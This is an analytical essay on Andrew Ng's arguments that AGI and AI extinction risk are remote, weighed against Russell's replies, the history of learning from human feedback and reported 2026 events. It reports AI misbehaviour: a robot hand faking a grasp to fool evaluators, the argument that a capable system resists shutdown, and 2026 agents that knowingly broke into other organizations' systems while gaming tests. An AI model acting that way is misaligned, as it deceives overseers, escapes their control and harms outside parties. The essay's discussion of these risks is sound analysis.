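OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the announcement, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now". He was less definite about which model crossed most people's threshold for AGI, saying it might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors.

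*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a research association, assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. It points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Its evidence includes Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and then plan its moves.

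Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could continue. The 62.7% score came from the maximum reasoning setting, while the 99.9% score came from a different one. At the maximum setting, the second setup scored 98.6%, so memory accounts for nearly all of the gap.

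The standard setup is better for comparing models, but the higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people do not lose their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to succeed in the standard setup.

Even the lower score was a large advance over the 0.43% and 0.18% that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported for those two models about four months earlier. In July, OpenAI had also found that an older model's scores tripled when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Earlier low scores therefore understated what some models could do.

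These results are directly relevant to Ng's argument about learning. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions that successful players needed for each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. Astra's original training required enormous amounts of data, but it then learned these new games from less experience than people did.

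Learning to drive a truck in a rainforest is much harder than learning the games, which are small and where the same action always has the same effect. A driver has to deal with mud, poor visibility and the risk of damage during practice. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

AI's mathematical proofs challenge Ng's other example, the PhD thesis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Astra then formalized and verified the proof. Either result would be an extraordinary achievement for a doctoral student.

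The AGI Society rightly notes that the Navier–Stokes proof cannot show that Astra is AGI, because a stronger model produced it. The proof matters more for Ng's forecast, which is about what the whole field can build. In mathematics, AI has already done the hardest part of a thesis, which is producing an important new result. But a thesis in history or biology may require archives, fieldwork or laboratory experiments, and the proof is little evidence that AI can do that work. Astra also did much worse on ordinary computer work than on mathematics. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

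### How much depends on the definition

In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when AI could start and build a technology company worth $1 billion, and Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." Kahn notes that Huang did not require the company to stay that valuable. In the same conversation, Huang put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Ng responded to Huang's claim in an August interview, before Astra appeared. According to the summary in The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), he said that he and Huang disagreed because they defined AGI differently.

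Ng's explanation is convincing for that exchange, because an AI could create a briefly valuable company and still be unable to learn to drive a truck. Ng also pointed out that definitions can have financial consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, though he said a renegotiation had removed that incentive. According to Kahn, The Information reported in 2024 that the contract defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

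The September claims are harder to resolve because Huang and Brockman did not define AGI. By Ng's definition, the public evidence does not show that Astra was AGI, but it does show rapid progress on learning something new from little experience and producing original research, two abilities he used to explain why AGI was distant.

Ng's forecast would remain controversial even if everyone accepted his definition. PYMNTS cites a study in which AI experts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers collected those forecasts in 2023, well before the results on ARC-AGI-3 and the recent proofs. Ng's standard is easier to meet, yet in 2026 he said AGI was "many decades" away, when the experts' date was about two decades off. The difference in definitions therefore cannot explain why he expects a longer wait.

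## The comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Ng made his best-known remark about AI in February 2015, in a Fusion interview that Splinter now carries. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in a few hundred years people may have colonized Mars and might be dying from pollution there, but that for now "it's just not productive to work on that".

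Ng accepted that some AI might turn evil in the distant future, but said he did not know how to work on something so far away.

Ng returned to the subject that March in a keynote at Nvidia's conference in San Jose. insideHPC (2015) posted the talk with a summary in which Ng promised to separate hype about deep learning from reality, with examples of hype ranging from world peace to "evil killer robots". Jensen Huang had interviewed Musk at the same conference two days earlier and asked about his warning that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", according to BabelTechReviews' *Nvidia's GTC 2015 Wrap-Up* (2015). Musk replied that self-driving cars were only a narrow form of AI. Musk and Ng therefore agreed that the AI of the day was limited, but disagreed about whether to worry yet about what might follow.

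Ng repeated the comparison for years, with variations. In March 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng did not object to committees studying killer robots but did not want to sit on one. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, a Quora answer, Ng added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He used the comparison again in his 2017 talk at Stanford.

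Another version of the comparison ends with "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) contrasted it with an open letter in which 116 technology figures urged the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The comparison is not a rebuttal to that letter, because a weapon can pick its own targets without human-level AI.

### The argument in four premises

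Ng never set the argument out formally, but his statements contain these premises:

1. AI could turn against people only with technology far beyond today's.
2. That technology is probably centuries away.
3. Nobody can do useful work on a danger before knowing what technology will cause it.
4. Attention to evil AI comes at the expense of real harms, above all job loss.

In the Fusion interview, Ng concluded only that he should work on something else. He went further in his Quora answer, writing that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

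Readers noticed the ambiguity at once. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 discussion on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter pointed out that Ng had said only that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Another replied that Ng's comparison to a problem that would be absurd to work on suggested that worrying about AI is ridiculous too.

### Does distance justify waiting?

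Ng gave Fortune (2015) a technical reason to think the danger was remote: supervised learning was "such a narrow form of learning", and computers had only rudimentary ways of learning without labels. That reason is weaker now that developers turn language models into agents that plan and act. Russell (2023) told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that an agent does not need a robot body to have large effects, since software can already send email, buy goods and hire people.

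Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known reply to the Mars comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an article based on it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. In the article, he accepts for the sake of argument that superhuman AI is far off, but replies that the right time to start depends on both when a danger will arrive and how long a solution will take. He argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to respond.

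If dangerous AI is 60 years away and a solution takes 20 years, people can wait 40 years before they begin. If the solution takes 70 years, they are already ten years late. Nobody knows either number, so the technology being far off does not by itself make it safe to postpone the work. Ng himself now forecasts AGI in decades rather than centuries, which leaves less room for error.

Russell also objects to the choice of Mars. Planning for overpopulation there seems silly partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to the planet, but companies are spending heavily on making AI more capable. Russell thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

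This exposes a flaw in the comparison, but Ng could answer that AI researchers in 2015 did not know how a dangerous AI would work. People planning a Mars colony, by contrast, know that humans need oxygen, so engineers can start building equipment to supply it. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, made a similar objection to the asteroid example, saying that people do not know even the rough outlines of such distant AI. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and understand the physics needed to deflect it. Russell's example shows that distance is a poor reason to wait, but it does not show that early work on AI would succeed.

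### Early work that proved useful

Whether early work can help is partly a historical question, and research on learning from human feedback is a good test. In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Dario Amodei, who had worked in Ng's group at Baidu, was a co-author. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but for many tasks people cannot write down a formula that captures what they want. The paper linked this difficulty to concerns that AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human values, citing Russell among others.

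The method works in three steps, which the computer repeats:

1. An agent acts, and a person watches pairs of short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. The agent learns by reinforcement to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score. If the scores in two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

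$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. The team used about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without having to define a backflip mathematically.

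In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed later that year, and learning from human feedback became a standard part of training AI assistants.

A defender of Ng would be partly right to say that Christiano and colleagues solved a practical problem with the AI of 2017, not a problem with a future superintelligence. But their method also depends on people recognizing good behaviour, which may become harder as AI grows more capable. OpenAI reported an early failure of this kind, in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

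Even so, the example is strong evidence against the premise that useful work has to wait. The researchers did not know what future AI would look like, but they found a small version of the problem in existing systems, and their solution carried over to far more capable ones. Nobody can start work on overpopulation on Mars in a similar way.

### Job loss as the more urgent problem

Ng was more worried about job losses than about evil AI. He told the Fusion interviewer that AI might displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. In 2016 he suggested a basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. He doubted that the United States was ready for one, so he proposed paying people to study instead. According to Lynch (2017), he said in his 2017 Stanford talk that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash job displacement, and that Silicon Valley needed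 to own up to the problem.

This was a serious concern, and Ng included himself among those responsible. But it is a reason to ignore extinction risk only if attention to one problem reduces attention to the other. Russell addressed both in his Senate statement, listing AI's effect on jobs among the serious risks of existing systems before turning to the control of future ones.

Ng replied, in his own statement to the same Senate forum, that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI. He added that fear of contributing to human extinction was putting some students off the field. Both effects are plausible, but he gave no example of a measure to protect workers that had failed because of extinction fears. He also did not list job loss among the harms in that statement. His examples were now unsafe medical devices, unfair lending software and disinformation.

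Ng's two positions are also in some tension. The more human work AI can do, the harder it is to argue that powerful AI is far off. He could answer that many systems, each doing one task, might replace a lot of workers without coming close to AGI. That was a reasonable view in 2015, but it is less persuasive now that one model can do many kinds of work.

### Intelligence and sentience

As another reason for doubting that AI would turn evil, Ng told the Fusion interviewer that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience or consciousness, although computers were becoming more intelligent, which was useful in cars and search engines. At Stanford he again said there was "no clear path" to sentient AI.

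Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain. Ng may well be right that nobody knows how to create it, but AI can do harm without it. Russell told the Senate that films had misled people by presenting unexpected consciousness as the threat. He wrote that the problem is competence, as it is for a person who loses at chess to a better program. The program can win without wanting anything in the human sense.

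In Russell's argument, people give a machine an objective that leaves out something they value, and a capable machine then finds a plan that achieves the objective but damages what they left out. The machine also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Yann LeCun had argued that AI would lack destructive drives such as self-preservation unless people built them in. Russell replied that self-preservation would arise anyway, as a step towards almost any other goal.

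The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different objection, arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing for people. Russell answered that the program could fully understand those problems and still carry on, because its objective gave them no weight.

Language models complicate this argument because their developers first train them to imitate human writing rather than to pursue one fixed objective. Russell considers this worse, since the models may absorb human goals that nobody can identify. Ng was more hopeful, writing in 2023 that advanced systems were already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. This is a stronger defence than the one about sentience because it addresses what an AI will do, but it holds only if a system that knows what people want also acts on that knowledge.

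### The one-in-10-million estimate

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, for the forum on 6 December 2023, Ng replaced the Mars comparison with a calculation. He imagined one way AI could cause human extinction within 100 years, estimated the probability of each step and multiplied the estimates.

| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
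| Other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | Less than 1 in 100 |
| The rogue system gains the means to do it | Less than 1 in 100 |
| All three | Less than 1 in 10 million |

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. He offered it as an example of how to estimate such risks, though he said he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small".

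Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is the probability of its step given that the earlier steps have happened. If one leading system has gone wrong because of a common training method, others may share the fault and be less likely to report the problem. A system that has escaped detection may also be unusually capable. Changing the last two figures to 1 in 10 raises the total to 1 in 100,000, and using 1 in 10 for all three raises it to 1 in 1,000. Ng gave brief reasons for his figures but no data, so the result mostly reflects his confidence. It also covers only one route to extinction.

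The calculation still improves on the Mars comparison because critics can say which step they dispute. Ng also urged Congress to fund government agencies to work out realistic scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate their probability. That is productive work on a danger he considered remote, and in 2015 he had said he did not know how to do such work.

### The warnings and incidents of 2026

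By September 2026 the warnings had become much louder. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views. In response, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of existential risk were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

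The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, also a sceptic, argued that AI was already causing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also credited Coxon with showing what people inside the leading companies were thinking.

AI companies faced a more concrete problem in 2026, when agents running on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went beyond what their developers intended, and some entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue about fears of AI from Ng's newsletter The Batch, covered these incidents. In his opening letter, Ng wrote that AI's power meant the field had "real problems to solve", but also that people had long used fear-mongering to gain publicity or influence politicians.

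The article on the incidents treated them as serious engineering failures. It explained that the agents in the largest case had been trying to pass a test, not to seize power. OpenAI attributed their behaviour partly to training that had reinforced cheating and to tasks they could not finish. The newsletter recommended better training, isolation and monitoring, and rejected a pause in AI development.

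These incidents weaken the premise that AI can act against people's wishes only with technology far beyond today's, because they show that existing systems can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not want. They are not evidence that extinction is likely, since nobody died and the agents were not trying to harm humanity. People could recognize the damage without first deciding whether the agents were sentient.

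They also count against the reason Ng gave the Senate for his lowest figure. According to The Batch, the agents in the largest case recognized that their intrusion was unethical and went ahead anyway, so knowing what people wanted did not stop them. Detection was not guaranteed either. OpenAI said its monitors would have flagged the breach more than a day in advance, but it had not used them on those tests.

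The remedies in The Batch, training agents to stop and monitoring them when they do not, are hard to reconcile with the premise that useful work on controlling AI must wait. Safety researchers already work on both, and the same measures might help with more dangerous systems. They also address present harm, so in this case work on controlling AI does not compete with work on real problems.

The incidents also raise a difficulty for Ng's approach to regulation. He told the Senate that governments should regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying technology alone. He described a model still being tested in a company's data centre as "essentially a piece of math". Yet some of the 2026 agents affected outside organizations while their models were still being tested, before any company had turned them into products.

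### Who benefits from fear, and from reassurance

Ng's charge of self-interest goes back at least to his Senate statement. He wrote that large companies exaggerate the danger to obtain licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" and keep out new entrants and open-source competitors. He added that non-profits raise money to fight "phantoms", and that some individuals gain attention and speaking fees. He accepted that some worried people are sincere.

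Large companies do have the incentive he describes, since they can afford to comply with rules that would burden a startup. But this does not show that they coordinated the warnings of September 2026. Constantin reported that The Next Web had found people imitating one another and no sign of coordination. Within days, technology workers were copying the format of Coxon's resignation post as a joke.

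Ng has commercial interests of his own. He runs AI Fund, which raised $175 million in 2018 to back AI startups, and he joined Amazon's board in 2024. Light regulation would probably help many of the companies he invests in, and AI Fund republished his Senate statement on its website. None of this shows that he is insincere. His doubts about evil AI are older than the fund, though he was already working for an AI company when he first compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

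People on both sides stand to gain from being believed, but that has no bearing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. The fear also predates the industry. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture, which Russell quoted to the Senate, that people should at some stage expect machines to take control.
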